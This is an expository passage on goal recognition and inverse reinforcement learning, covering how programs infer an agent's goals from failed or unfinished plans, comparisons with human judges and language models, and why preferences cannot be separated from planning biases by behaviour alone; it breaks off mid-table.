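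An observer who has watched an agent before can learn its habits instead of assuming how it plans. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) trained a program to imitate earlier runs towards each possible goal, then checked which imitation best matched a new run. In one test, several routes to each of two goals were equally short, but the agent always took the same one. The program identified every goal correctly from the first 20% to 40% of the route. Another program, which had learned the value of each action but not the agent's habits, did about as well as chance.

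In another test, the agent turned all the way around before every move but kept to the same path. The researchers scored the programs from 0 to 1 with a measure that penalizes both missed goals and wrong guesses. With six possible goals and 30% of the route visible, three versions of the imitation method scored between 0.77 and 0.84, while the rival method scored 0.57. The rival method did slightly better on efficient runs when there were two or four goals and 10% of the route was visible.

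These odd turns wasted time but never made a goal unreachable. To recognize an agent's goal in this way after it wasted a key, the program would need earlier examples of agents that wasted a key while seeking the same gem. No such examples exist for a plan that nobody has tried before.

### Agreement with human judges

Agreement tests usually report a correlation, which is 1 if the program's probabilities rise and fall in exact proportion to people's and 0 if there is no such relation. In a pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked people to judge ten runs of the gem puzzle, six of them inefficient or failed. SIPS had a correlation of 0.89 with their average judgments, while Bayesian IRL with advance access had 0.51. The study had only eight judges according to the paper, and five according to its supplement.

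Alanqary and colleagues ran larger experiments in 2021, with a model that allowed for confused goals and slips as well as short-sighted plans. After excluding people who failed comprehension checks or scored too few points, they had 18 judges for the gem puzzle and 27 for Block Words. The full model's inferences correlated with the judges' average answers at 0.87 for the gem puzzle and 0.86 for Block Words.

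The judges earned money according to the probability they gave the true goal, and the researchers removed the least accurate judges. The model's agreement with the remaining judges is therefore somewhat better evidence of accuracy than agreement with an unselected group would be. However, the experiments can't show how well the model matches people who are bad at the task.

In the run where the agent wasted its key on the first door to the red gem, the researchers had set that gem as the goal. As soon as the agent opened the door, the full model and the human judges both correctly favoured the red gem, but the Boltzmann model did not.

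On several other kinds of run, simpler models did as well or better:

| Type of run | Result |
|---|---|
| Gem puzzle, short-sighted plans | The full model matched people best, both on failures and on detours. |
| Gem puzzle, slips | Models with only random slips did slightly better than the full model. |
| Block Words, misspelled goals | The full model matched people best. |
| Block Words, short-sighted plans or slips | Some simpler models did slightly better than the full model. |

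The case for modelling short-sighted plans therefore rests mainly on the gem puzzle, where one bad plan can cause a long detour or a permanent failure.

Alanqary and colleagues also chose each model's settings to maximize its correlation with the same judgments they used to compare the models. This can favour a model with more settings to adjust, such as theirs. To check for this, they compared the models across many settings, and their full model usually still performed best. A stricter test would choose the settings using some runs and measure agreement on others.

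Even when the program's answers closely match people's, the two may reach them in different ways. When Alanqary and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake, participants noticed 81% of the mistakes in the gem puzzle and 70% in Block Words, but they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. The researchers concluded that people can infer a goal accurately without consciously recognizing the mistake. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, the program matched people slightly better when the simulated planner used a cruder search than A\*, so people may not simulate another person's search in much detail when there are hundreds of possible goals.

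Correlations can also be higher just because the list of goals is longer. Suppose people divide their guesses equally between "pink" and "pine", while a program divides its probability equally between "pink" and "pint". If the list contains five words, the correlation is 0.17. If it contains 100, the correlation is 0.49, because the other 97 words get no guesses from the people and zero probability from the program. The overlap between their guesses is one third in both cases, and *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* used overlap for this reason.

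*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) extended agreement tests to agents that physically handle building blocks. Participants saw an action and chose which of two final structures the agent intended. In other trials, they made judgments about actions. The model's judgments had a correlation of 0.88 with people's, significantly higher than any rival model's. The researchers preregistered the experiment, which made it harder to adjust the design or analysis to suit the result. But choosing between two goals is much easier than most inferences about long-term plans.

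### Language models as goal recognizers

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* tested how well four language models could infer known goals in four kinds of planning problem without worked examples. The models received between 10% and 100% of the actions in a plan and rated each goal on a list. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those with the highest rating. The researchers compared the models with a program that counts how many of each goal's required steps the agent has already taken.

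| Program | Accuracy with 10% of actions | Accuracy with all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Required-step counter | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 25% |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, seemed to do much better than the step counter when given few actions. But it tied an average of 4.9 goals for the highest rating, compared with 1.3 for the step counter, so it had more chances to include the right one. GPT-4o hardly improved with ten times as much evidence. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the test, improved but often settled on one goal too soon. Qwen 3.5-9B frequently returned no usable answer.

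The models had to give their ratings before explaining them, and the researchers suggest that asking for the reasoning first might help. The test also used only actions from plans that achieve the true goal, so it did not show whether a language model would recognize an agent's goal after the agent wasted its key.

### What short puzzles can show

Small puzzles let an experimenter change one thing at a time. For example, two agents can start in the same place and want the same gem, with only one wasting its key. Any difference in the inference must then come from the mistake. Such comparisons showed that a model can perform well on harmless slips but badly on poor plans.

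Small puzzles are weaker evidence about how often a program would correctly infer a person's long-term goals. The experimenters put the true goal on a short list, and the agent kept that goal throughout the run. The agent and the observer also knew the same map. The experimenters knew the right answer even for human players, because the players had been given their goals. Nobody has a known answer to check an inference against when a person spends ten years on a book and leaves it unfinished.

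Tests on short plans can also miss errors in the model of the agent. Suppose the model is slightly wrong about how someone plans, so that each action raises the odds of the wrong goal by 2%. After 30 actions, this multiplies those odds by 1.8, which other evidence may easily outweigh. After 1,000 actions, it multiplies them by about 400 million. A program could therefore pass every test on short puzzles and still assign a high probability to the wrong goal in a long project, despite having more evidence.

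### A checklist for judging a new system

1. Find out who or what produced the actions. A program has an advantage if the test agents use the planner it assumes, so look for results on people too.
2. Look for a separate score on plans that failed irreversibly. An overall score can be high even if the program gets all of these wrong.
3. Check how many goals were on the list, whether the true one was always there, and what score guessing would earn.
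4. Look at the results early in the record as well as near the end, since an unfinished plan may stop early.
5. Check the probabilities as well as the rankings. Among the goals to which the program gives 80%, about 80% should be correct.
6. Compare the program with simpler ones that had enough time to finish their calculations. Compare the running times separately, including the time each program takes to start.
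7. If the test used human judges, find out how accurate they were and how closely they agreed with one another.
8. Check whether the researchers chose the program's settings using the same data on which they report its performance.
9. Compare the length of the test plans with the length of the plans the system is meant to interpret.

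## Working out why a plan stopped

An observer who has inferred the right goal may not know whether the agent is still pursuing it. SIPS cannot determine this, because it assumes that the agent has the same goal throughout the record.

Suppose an observer knows only that Marta wrapped a present for her sister on Monday and that it is still on Marta's hall table on Friday evening. At least five explanations fit these facts.

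| Explanation | What happened | Does Marta still want to post the parcel? |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | On Tuesday she decided to keep the present. | No |
| Delay | Every day she decides to post it tomorrow. | Yes |
| False belief | She thinks the post office is shut all week, but it is open. | Yes |
| Temptation | She sets out with it every day, but stops at a café and stays until the post office has closed. | Yes, except when she is near the café |
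| A goal she never had | She wrapped it to give to her sister in person next month. | No, and she never did |

Anyone who wants to help Marta needs to know which explanation is right. If she is wrong about the opening hours, she needs to hear the correct ones. If she keeps putting the trip off, she might like someone else to post the parcel. Neither will help if she has changed her mind.

Plans also stop because the agent did not look far enough ahead, as when the agent in the corridor wasted its key. Others stop because circumstances changed, as when a person joins a gym and then breaks a leg, an example from *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014). Kleinberg and Oren point out that people also often drop plans when nothing important has changed. This is harder to explain, because if an agent had good reason to start and its preferences are consistent, it would still have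 good reason to continue.

### Abandonment

In *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, Geib and Goldman (2003) proposed inferring that an agent has given up a goal when a run of its actions contributes nothing to that goal. They set out the details in *Recognition plan/goal abandonment* (2003), a patent application for a program that protects computer systems, such as the controls of a chemical plant, by working out what their users are trying to do. A program that never treats a goal as abandoned accumulates plans that nobody intends to finish, and considering them all slows it down.

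Earlier programs avoided the problem. Some considered only the agent's current goal, and some assumed that the agent would eventually return to any goal it had interrupted. Others relied on people to report that they had given up a goal, which is unreliable when monitoring intruders.

Geib and Goldman's method uses a *pending set*, which contains every action that the agent's earlier actions have made possible and that would advance one of its goals. If the agent still has a particular goal, it should sooner or later choose a pending action that contributes to it. The probability that it chooses no such action between steps s and t is

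P(no contribution) = ∏ (1 − mᵢ / nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of actions in the pending set at step i, and mᵢ is the number of those that would contribute to the goal. The ∏ multiplies the terms for steps s to t. The formula assumes that the agent is equally likely to choose any pending action, though Geib and Goldman say the method does not depend on this.

In one example, one goal takes three actions in a fixed order, and two other goals take one action each. After the agent has done the first two actions of the long plan, its pending actions are the third action of that plan and the two single actions. The agent has a 2/3 chance of choosing one of the single actions next. If it does, two pending actions remain, and it has a 1/2 chance of passing over the long plan again. The probability of passing over the long plan twice is therefore 1/3, which is too high to suggest that the agent has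 given up on it.

When the probability falls below a threshold set by the user, the program marks the goal as abandoned and removes its actions from the pending set. With a threshold of 5%, the program marks the goal as abandoned after five idle steps if one of two pending actions would contribute to it, but after 29 if only one of ten would. The program may have several explanations of what the agent is doing, each with its own goals and plans. It applies the test within each explanation, then adds up the probabilities of those in which it marked the goal as abandoned.

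A full Bayesian calculation would have to include every combination of goals that the agent might drop after each action. With ten goals, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. It would also require a prior probability of the agent dropping each goal. The threshold avoids both requirements, but it doesn't account for how committed the agent was initially.

For a single goal, the Bayesian calculation is easy. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that an agent is still pursuing a goal, and that an agent pursuing it would contribute to it with probability 0.3 at each step. An agent that has given up never contributes. After ten idle steps, the probability that the agent is still pursuing the goal is

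0.9 × 0.7¹⁰ / (0.9 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.1) = 0.20

If the agent would contribute with probability only 0.02 at each step, the same ten idle steps leave the probability at 0.88. It takes about 177 idle steps to bring it down to 0.20.

| Chance that an active pursuer contributes at each step | After 10 idle steps | After 50 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.04 | Under 0.001 |
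| 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.14 |

A slow project therefore looks like an abandoned one for a long time, and an observer who overestimates its usual pace will conclude too early that it has been abandoned. If the observer thinks paces of 0.3 and 0.02 are equally likely, ten idle steps leave the probability at 0.79.

The prior matters too. An agent that contributes to its goal 30% of the time has a 0.028 probability of being idle for ten steps in a row, so a test with a 5% threshold would classify the goal as abandoned. But an observer who began 99% sure that the agent was pursuing the goal would still be 74% sure after those ten steps.

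These calculations treat every step as a separate chance to contribute, but people often work in bursts. If a woman works on her novel only in the summer holidays, nine months without a new page are almost no evidence that she has given it up. The observer should compare the gap with her previous gaps, which requires a record long enough to include some. A single new page would be strong evidence that she had not given up, unless she had some other reason to write it.

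Working inefficiently is weaker evidence of abandonment than not working at all. *Detecting commitment abandonment by monitoring sub optimal steps* points out that agents often depart from the best plan because they are pursuing several goals or cannot plan optimally. Its method also looks for dead ends, where the agent can no longer reach the goal, and it detected broken commitments in nearly all of its tests. Someone relying on an agent that has reached a dead end can conclude that the commitment will not be met, but not that the agent stopped wanting to meet it. The agent that wasted its key was still trying to get the gem when it reached a dead end.

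An agent that gives up one goal for another leaves more evidence than one that simply stops. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a mason who is laying bricks with a robot's help when a rainstorm drives the crew indoors. The site is too noisy for the mason to explain the change, but the robot could infer it when he reaches for drywall screws.

Their program keeps several subsets of the person's past actions that might be relevant to the current goal. If no subset fits any known goal once the latest action is added, the program infers that the person has switched goals. It then looks for past actions that could serve a new goal, discarding the most specialized ones first. In cooking tests with up to 30 recipes, it predicted goals better than three other methods. But it cannot detect a switch while the person's actions still fit the old goal. If someone chopping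 vegetables for a salad decides to make a stew instead, the program cannot detect the change until she does something that the salad doesn't need.

### False belief

An agent may also stop because it was wrong about the world. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who goes to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes she knew it was closed may conclude that she wanted a walk rather than a drink.

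Suppose the observer initially thinks that a drink and a walk are equally likely goals. The traveller would take this route 10% of the time if she wanted a walk. If she wanted a drink, she would take it 90% of the time if she thought the café was open and 1% of the time if she knew it was closed. An observer who assumes that she knew gives the drink a probability of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or 9%. An observer who thinks there is an even chance that she did not know gives it 82%. (These numbers are invented.)

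A person's false beliefs can make an observer miss their goal or infer one they don't have. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects. They also describe someone who keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them. A program that doesn't model forgetting might infer that resetting passwords is the goal.

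*More Than Irrational* (2025) models people who make the best decisions they can with an imperfect memory. While observing someone's actions, its program infers both how limited their memory is and what they currently believe. The method assumes that the person and the program both know how the environment works. The paper also acknowledges that its memory model is probably too simple for real people.

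People can also be wrong about how long a plan will take. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) describes a graduate student who loses sleep working towards a deadline and then misses it. The student presumably wanted neither outcome, but underestimated how long the paper would take. A model that assumes people make only random errors cannot distinguish this from the opposite case, in which the student overestimated the time required and wanted to finish even later. An observer who knows that people usually underestimate how long tasks take can correct for this.

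Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied false beliefs about what actions do. A driver who skids on an icy road may have steered in a way that would have worked on a dry one. Their program first uses people's attempts at tasks with known goals to infer what those people believe their actions do. It then uses those inferred beliefs to work out what the same people want when their goals are unknown.

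In the first stage, the observer has to see several different tasks. If an observer had only watched Marta go to the post office, the observer could explain any turn by assuming she believed it led straight there. Watching her go to the market and the library as well would rule out most such explanations, because her beliefs about the streets have to fit all three trips.

Reddy and colleagues tested this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The program found that their actions fit a slower version of the game better. It then inferred where each player was trying to move next and chose the action that would have that effect in the real game. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often. Their agreement with the statement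 "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that the program inferred something useful about what the players intended, but weaker evidence that it recovered their beliefs, which nobody could check directly. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which may have made the game easier whatever the players believed. The method assumes that a player's beliefs stay the same, so it suits a practised but clumsy player better than someone who is still learning.

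### Temptation

Marta could know all the relevant facts and still stop at the café every day. One explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an agent gives a reward d steps in the future the weight

1 / (1 + kd)

The number k sets how steeply the weight falls. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, the values are 3.23 and 3.44, so the agent prefers to wait for the $110. On day 30, it changes its mind and takes the $100. Skalse and Abate note that exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for every step of delay, is the only kind that never causes such reversals.

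Agents also differ in whether they foresee these changes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) distinguishes a *naive* agent, which assumes its present preferences will last, from a *sophisticated* agent, which correctly predicts that they will not. In the paper's example, Alice, who is naive, sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and she goes in there instead. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

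Alice's route is inefficient whether she wanted the café or the donuts, since another branch of the donut shop was closer to where she started. But an observer who knows she is naive can infer quite a lot about her preferences from the route. Suppose donuts are worth 10 to her and k = 1. When she sets out, the donut shop on her route is four steps away and the café is six. Near the donut shop, it is one step away and the café is three.

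- She heads for the café only if its value divided by 7 is more than 10 / 5, so the café must be worth more than 14.
- She gives in only if its value divided by 4 is less than 10 / 2, so the café must be worth less than 20.

Her detour therefore suggests that she values the café more than the donuts, but not much more than that. An observer who considered only where she ended up would conclude that she prefers the donuts.

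Skalse and Abate use a gym membership to show how the same person can start a plan and then reject it. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits has a reward of 30. Each happens one step after the last, and going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the value of the whole plan at the start is

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

This is better than going home. After the purchase, exercise is immediate and its benefits are one step away, so the rest of the plan is worth

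−16 + 30/2 = −1

Going home is now better, although the agent has learned nothing and the gym has not changed. The agent's behavior depends on how it deals with the reversal.

| Agent | How it decides | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Sticks to the plan that looked best at the start | Buys the membership and exercises |
| Naive | Follows its current preference and expects to keep it | Buys the membership, then goes home |
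| Sophisticated | Predicts that it would not exercise | Goes home without buying |

The naive agent leaves evidence of its goal by paying for the membership. The sophisticated agent has the same rewards but looks just like someone who never wanted to get fit. Offering a membership with a penalty of 2 for not exercising could distinguish the two. The sophisticated agent would buy it, expecting to exercise because −1 is better than −2. Someone who saw no benefit in exercise would have no reason to accept the penalty.

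Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and type of discounting together. In one test, it was given three trips in which the same agent chose the donut shop twice and the vegetarian café once. The program estimated a probability of 0.59 ± 0.05 that the agent preferred the café. On the café trip, the agent took the long way round, as Beth did, which suggested that it was avoiding temptation. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the café trip as a random error.

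A probability of 0.59 is only slight support for the café, and it depends on the prior. The probability rose when Evans and colleagues gave very erratic behaviour a lower prior probability.

They also tested whether people draw similar conclusions:

- In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the agent had accurate information and had already seen it go to the café twice. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it.
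- In the second, 31 people explained a route like Alice's and 40 explained one like Beth's, without any earlier trips to go on. The agent might now be misinformed, and a noodle shop on Beth's route was closed. Explanations based on false beliefs or ordinary preferences scored higher than temptation, both for people and for the program.
- In the third, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% inferred that the agent preferred the café, with a margin of 7 percentage points either way.

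The second experiment shows how much the explanation depends on background knowledge. Someone who walks past a closed noodle shop on the way to the café may have been avoiding donuts, or may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. Temptation also requires preferences within a narrow range, such as 14 to 20 for Alice, so it is initially a less likely explanation when the observer knows little about the agent.

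The third result is close to the program's 59%, but its margin of error includes an even split, so the match is less impressive than it looks. The result still shows that people do not simply assume an agent prefers what it chooses most often. If they did, nearly all of them would have picked the donuts.

### Delay

An agent can want something, know how to get it and still put it off every day. Kleinberg and Oren adapt a story the economist George Akerlof told about himself. He had a package to send and lost a little each day he delayed, but every morning something else seemed more urgent. He sent it months later, when a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment.

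They explain this by *present bias*, a simpler alternative to hyperbolic discounting that exaggerates only immediate costs and benefits. Suppose posting the parcel takes Marta 10 points of effort, each day of delay loses her 1 point, and effort seems 50% worse on the day she makes it. Posting it today feels like losing 15 points, while posting it tomorrow feels like losing 10 + 1 = 11. So she waits, and tomorrow she makes the same comparison. If she has 14 days, she will post it on the last one, having lost 13 points by waiting and gained nothing.

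Until then, her record looks like abandonment. By day 13, the day before she posted it, an observer who expected her to act with probability 0.3 each day would have almost ruled out that she still meant to.

Steinhardt and Evans show how procrastination misleads inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Someone has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. The work carries a penalty of 1 point, and finishing brings a reward that falls very slightly with each day of delay. The observer knows the penalty and tries to infer the reward.

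They compared two models. One assumes that the person chooses optimally apart from random errors. Such a person should do the task on the first day or not at all, because waiting only reduces the reward. After six days of waiting, the model assigns a very high probability to the reward being worth less to her than the effort, which means she doesn't care much about the task. When she finishes it on the last day, the estimated reward jumps back to about where it started, because the model now treats all nine days as the choices of someone very erratic.

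The other model allows for hyperbolic discounting and infers its strength. It never assigns a high probability to the person not caring, because someone can care about the task and still put it off. Steinhardt and Evans note that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the models.

If the record had stopped on day six, the first model would have given a wrong answer with high confidence, and no later evidence would have corrected it. The second model's answer would still have been uncertain, which is more reasonable after six days of inaction.

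Present bias can also make someone start a project and then give it up. In another of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a project has two steps that take 1 and 4 units of effort, followed by a reward worth 7 units. The agent counts everything after the present step at half its value. At the start, the total effort seems to be 1 + 4/2 = 3 and the reward 7/2 = 3.5, so the agent begins. After the first step, the remaining effort is immediate and counts as the full 4, while the reward still counts as 3.5, so the agent quits.

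No fixed reward would lead a consistent agent to do this. It would start only if the reward were worth at least the total cost of 5, and would quit only if the reward were worth no more than the remaining 4. A model without present bias can therefore explain the behavior only as a slip or a change of goal.

A model with a constant level of present bias is probably too simple for most people. Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues (2016), in *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*, point out that such a model often predicts that people will either take the most efficient route to a goal or procrastinate indefinitely. They let the bias vary at random from one step to the next. This could explain why someone posts a parcel on an ordinary Wednesday after putting it off for two weeks, although an observer would need to see many such delays to estimate how the bias varies.

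### Which observation would separate the explanations

The obvious test is to ask Marta, but she may not want to admit that she is keeping her sister's present. Even a sincere answer can mislead, because if she is naive about her own delays, she will say she is going to post the parcel tomorrow.

Observing a person in a situation where the possible explanations predict different actions often helps show why the plan stopped. Ghose and colleagues designed their robot to create such situations. It does jobs that many recipes require, such as fetching yogurt for a smoothie or a parfait, and leaves the person with jobs that fewer recipes need. The person's next action is then more likely to reveal the new goal.

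For Marta's parcel, four observations are enough to distinguish all ten pairs of explanations.

| Observation | What would be informative | Pairs it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tells Marta that the post office is open | She posts the parcel that day, which suggests a false belief. | False belief from abandonment, delay, temptation and a goal she never had |
| The café closes for a day | She posts the parcel that day, which suggests temptation. | Temptation from abandonment, delay and a goal she never had |
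| The last posting day before her sister's birthday arrives | She posts the parcel at the last moment, which suggests delay. | Delay from abandonment and a goal she never had |
| The observer finds out what else she did on Monday | She bought postage for the parcel, which suggests that she meant to post it and later gave up. | Abandonment from a goal she never had |

Each test can mislead. Mentioning the post office also reminds Marta about the parcel, so she might go even if she already knew the opening hours. An observer could allow for this by first reminding her about the parcel without mentioning the hours. More than one explanation can also be true. If Marta is both misinformed and easily tempted, correcting her belief will get her to set out, but she will still stop at the café.

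An observer who has only an old record cannot run these tests, but can look in it for events that provide similar evidence. Useful examples would be a week when the café was closed for repairs, or an earlier birthday for which Marta posted a present on the last possible day. If the record contains no such events, the observer should keep several explanations of why the plan stopped open, even if the goal is clear.

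## Separating what an agent wants from how badly it plans

Any failed plan can also be interpreted as a successful plan to reach the outcome it produced. When the agent in the corridor used its only key on the first door, it may have been trying, short-sightedly, to get the red gem. It may also have wanted to open that door and have no key left, and planned perfectly. The observer could dismiss the second explanation earlier because it was given a list of gems and a model of how the agent plans. Without those, it has to infer both what the agent wants and how well the agent plans from the same actions.

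### Every reward function fits

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone cannot determine both what an agent wants and how badly it plans. Armstrong and Mindermann define a *planner* as any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes all of the agent's skill and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible if together they produce the agent's policy. To give the observer every advantage, Armstrong and Mindermann assume it already knows what the agent would do in every possible state.

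Even then, every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because one possible planner produces the agent's policy whatever reward function it is given.

Suppose the agent in the corridor can either open the first door or go to the storeroom, and it opens the door. Armstrong and Mindermann's method gives three extreme pairs of planner and reward function that fit this choice.

| Planner | Reward for opening the door | Reward for going to the storeroom | What a helper should do |
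|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Let the agent open the door |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Stop the agent from opening the door |
| Indifferent: opens the door whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Nothing, because the agent has no preference |

A short-sighted planner that wants the red gem also fits. All four explanations predict that the agent will open the door, so seeing it do so does not show which one is correct.

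Watching the agent in more puzzles would not help either. The perfect planner's reward function can give 1 point for whatever the agent does in each new puzzle, and the other two pairs can be extended in the same way. The problem is therefore worse than the ambiguity left by reward shaping and similar changes, because an observer can remove much of that ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments.

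A helper who doesn't know the agent's rewards can't rule out a large loss. Suppose the helper must choose between two actions for the agent, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. Always choosing the same action risks losing 2 points, the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 point, and no other rule has a lower worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

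### Why preferring simpler explanations fails

A perverse planner sounds far-fetched, so it is natural to hope that a preference for simple explanations would exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any compatible pair can be used to generate the agent's policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
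2. The three extreme pairs add only a few instructions to the policy, such as "do this whatever the rewards are", so they are among the simplest pairs.
3. A believable pair needs more information than the policy contains, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are.

Suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, the indifferent pair takes 1,010 and the believable pair takes 1,100. A common simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, so it makes the indifferent pair 2⁹⁰ times as probable as the believable one. Both pairs predict the agent's behaviour perfectly, so no further observation would change that ratio.

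The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the participants' biases would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. This evidence makes a short theory of human error seem unlikely, but it doesn't rule one out.

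A second result, which does not depend on that conjecture, is that reversing both the planner and the rewards in a believable pair leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program. If the observer concludes that the agent is short-sighted and wants the red gem, an almost equally simple explanation is that the agent wants to avoid the gem and plans in exactly the opposite way.

Both results assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign can be written briefly. Someone could invent a language that expressed the believable pair in a single symbol, but they would first have to know which pair that was. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help.

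People nevertheless often agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

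### Learning how the agent plans

With suitable assumptions, a program can learn an agent's biases without anyone specifying them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, first assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks. That assumption doesn't rule out the reversed pair, so they also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows its rewards in some of the tasks.

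The researchers tested 12 kinds of simulated agent on small grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 also made random errors. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how each agent planned, then used it to search for the rewards that would best explain the agent's behaviour. They scored these inferred rewards by planning perfectly for them and measuring how much of the available true reward the resulting plan collected.

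| What the program assumed about the agent | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Plans the same way in every task, with known rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 90% |
| Plans the same way in every task and is close to optimal | 85% to 86% |
| Is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Is perfectly optimal | 67% |
| Plans the same way in every task, with no other assumption | Under 3% |

One of the programs in the last row also predicted behaviour best. In new grids, it correctly predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, while no other program exceeded 64%. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

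The learned planner, a neural network, planned less accurately than an exact planning program. With the optimal agent, the exact program scored 98% and the network about 87%. Although the exact program assumed no bias, it also scored at least 87% with each biased agent that made no random errors. But it scored only 9% with the Boltzmann-rational agent, which does make random errors, so its advantage depended on the agent making few of them.

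Shah and colleagues concluded that the best approach for now would combine learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases. They acknowledged that people may have different biases in different tasks. Another difficulty is that nobody can give an observer thousands of tasks in which a real person's rewards are known.

A person's planning can also improve while they are being observed. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume that the agent becomes competent over time, rather than that it is already competent. In one version, the agent's average loss from acting suboptimally shrinks towards zero. In the other, its behaviour gradually approaches the Boltzmann rule. They prove that some methods can reliably infer preferences under these assumptions, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. Unfinished plans are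 hard for this approach because the record may stop while the agent is still learning.

### Using statements and other evidence

An observer can also assume that some kinds of behaviour reveal what the agent wants. Suppose a person playing the corridor puzzle groans when she reaches the second door. If groans indicate disappointment, she did not want to end up there without a key, which rules out the perfect planner. But a groan is also behaviour, and a perverse planner might groan when things are going well, so the link between groans and disappointment is a normative assumption.

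Asking the player what she wanted requires a similar assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people report about their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that an experimenter cannot check people's reports of their rewards without assuming which biases affect those reports. Still, if the player says she wanted the red gem and has no reason to lie, most observers would reasonably believe her.

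Evidence about how an agent makes decisions could help too. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. He bets very confidently, and she calls with a hand that only one unlikely combination can beat. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Knowing how she reasoned would show which goal she had, as long as the observer could interpret her thoughts correctly.

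A person's other values can also help to identify a mistake. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If the observer knows that he hates anchovies, a mistake is more likely. De Font-Reaulx argues that observers can infer many of a person's values from their other values, because people value some things as a means to other things. Someone who gets a flu vaccine probably values avoiding flu. The observer must still know some of the person's values and assume that the person is reasonably good at connecting means with ends.

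Some assumptions are about the rewards themselves. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an observer can identify an agent's rewards exactly if they know a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. Suppose Marta only has to choose between north and east, and she goes north 88% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, north must be worth 2 points more than east. If the observer also knows that choosing by coin toss would earn her zero on average, north must be worth 1 and east −1. The observer still needs the Boltzmann rule, because a planner indifferent to rewards would go north just as often under any rewards that meet this condition.

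### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In practice, observers usually adopt a standard model of the agent and hope that it is close enough. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors in the model are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. An error is harmless by the paper's weaker standard if the inferred rewards have the same best policies as the true rewards, and by its stricter standard if both rank all policies in the same order.

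| Observer's model | Harmless errors if only the best policies matter | Harmless errors if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent | None | None, and the observer may get the ranking wrong even if the model is correct |
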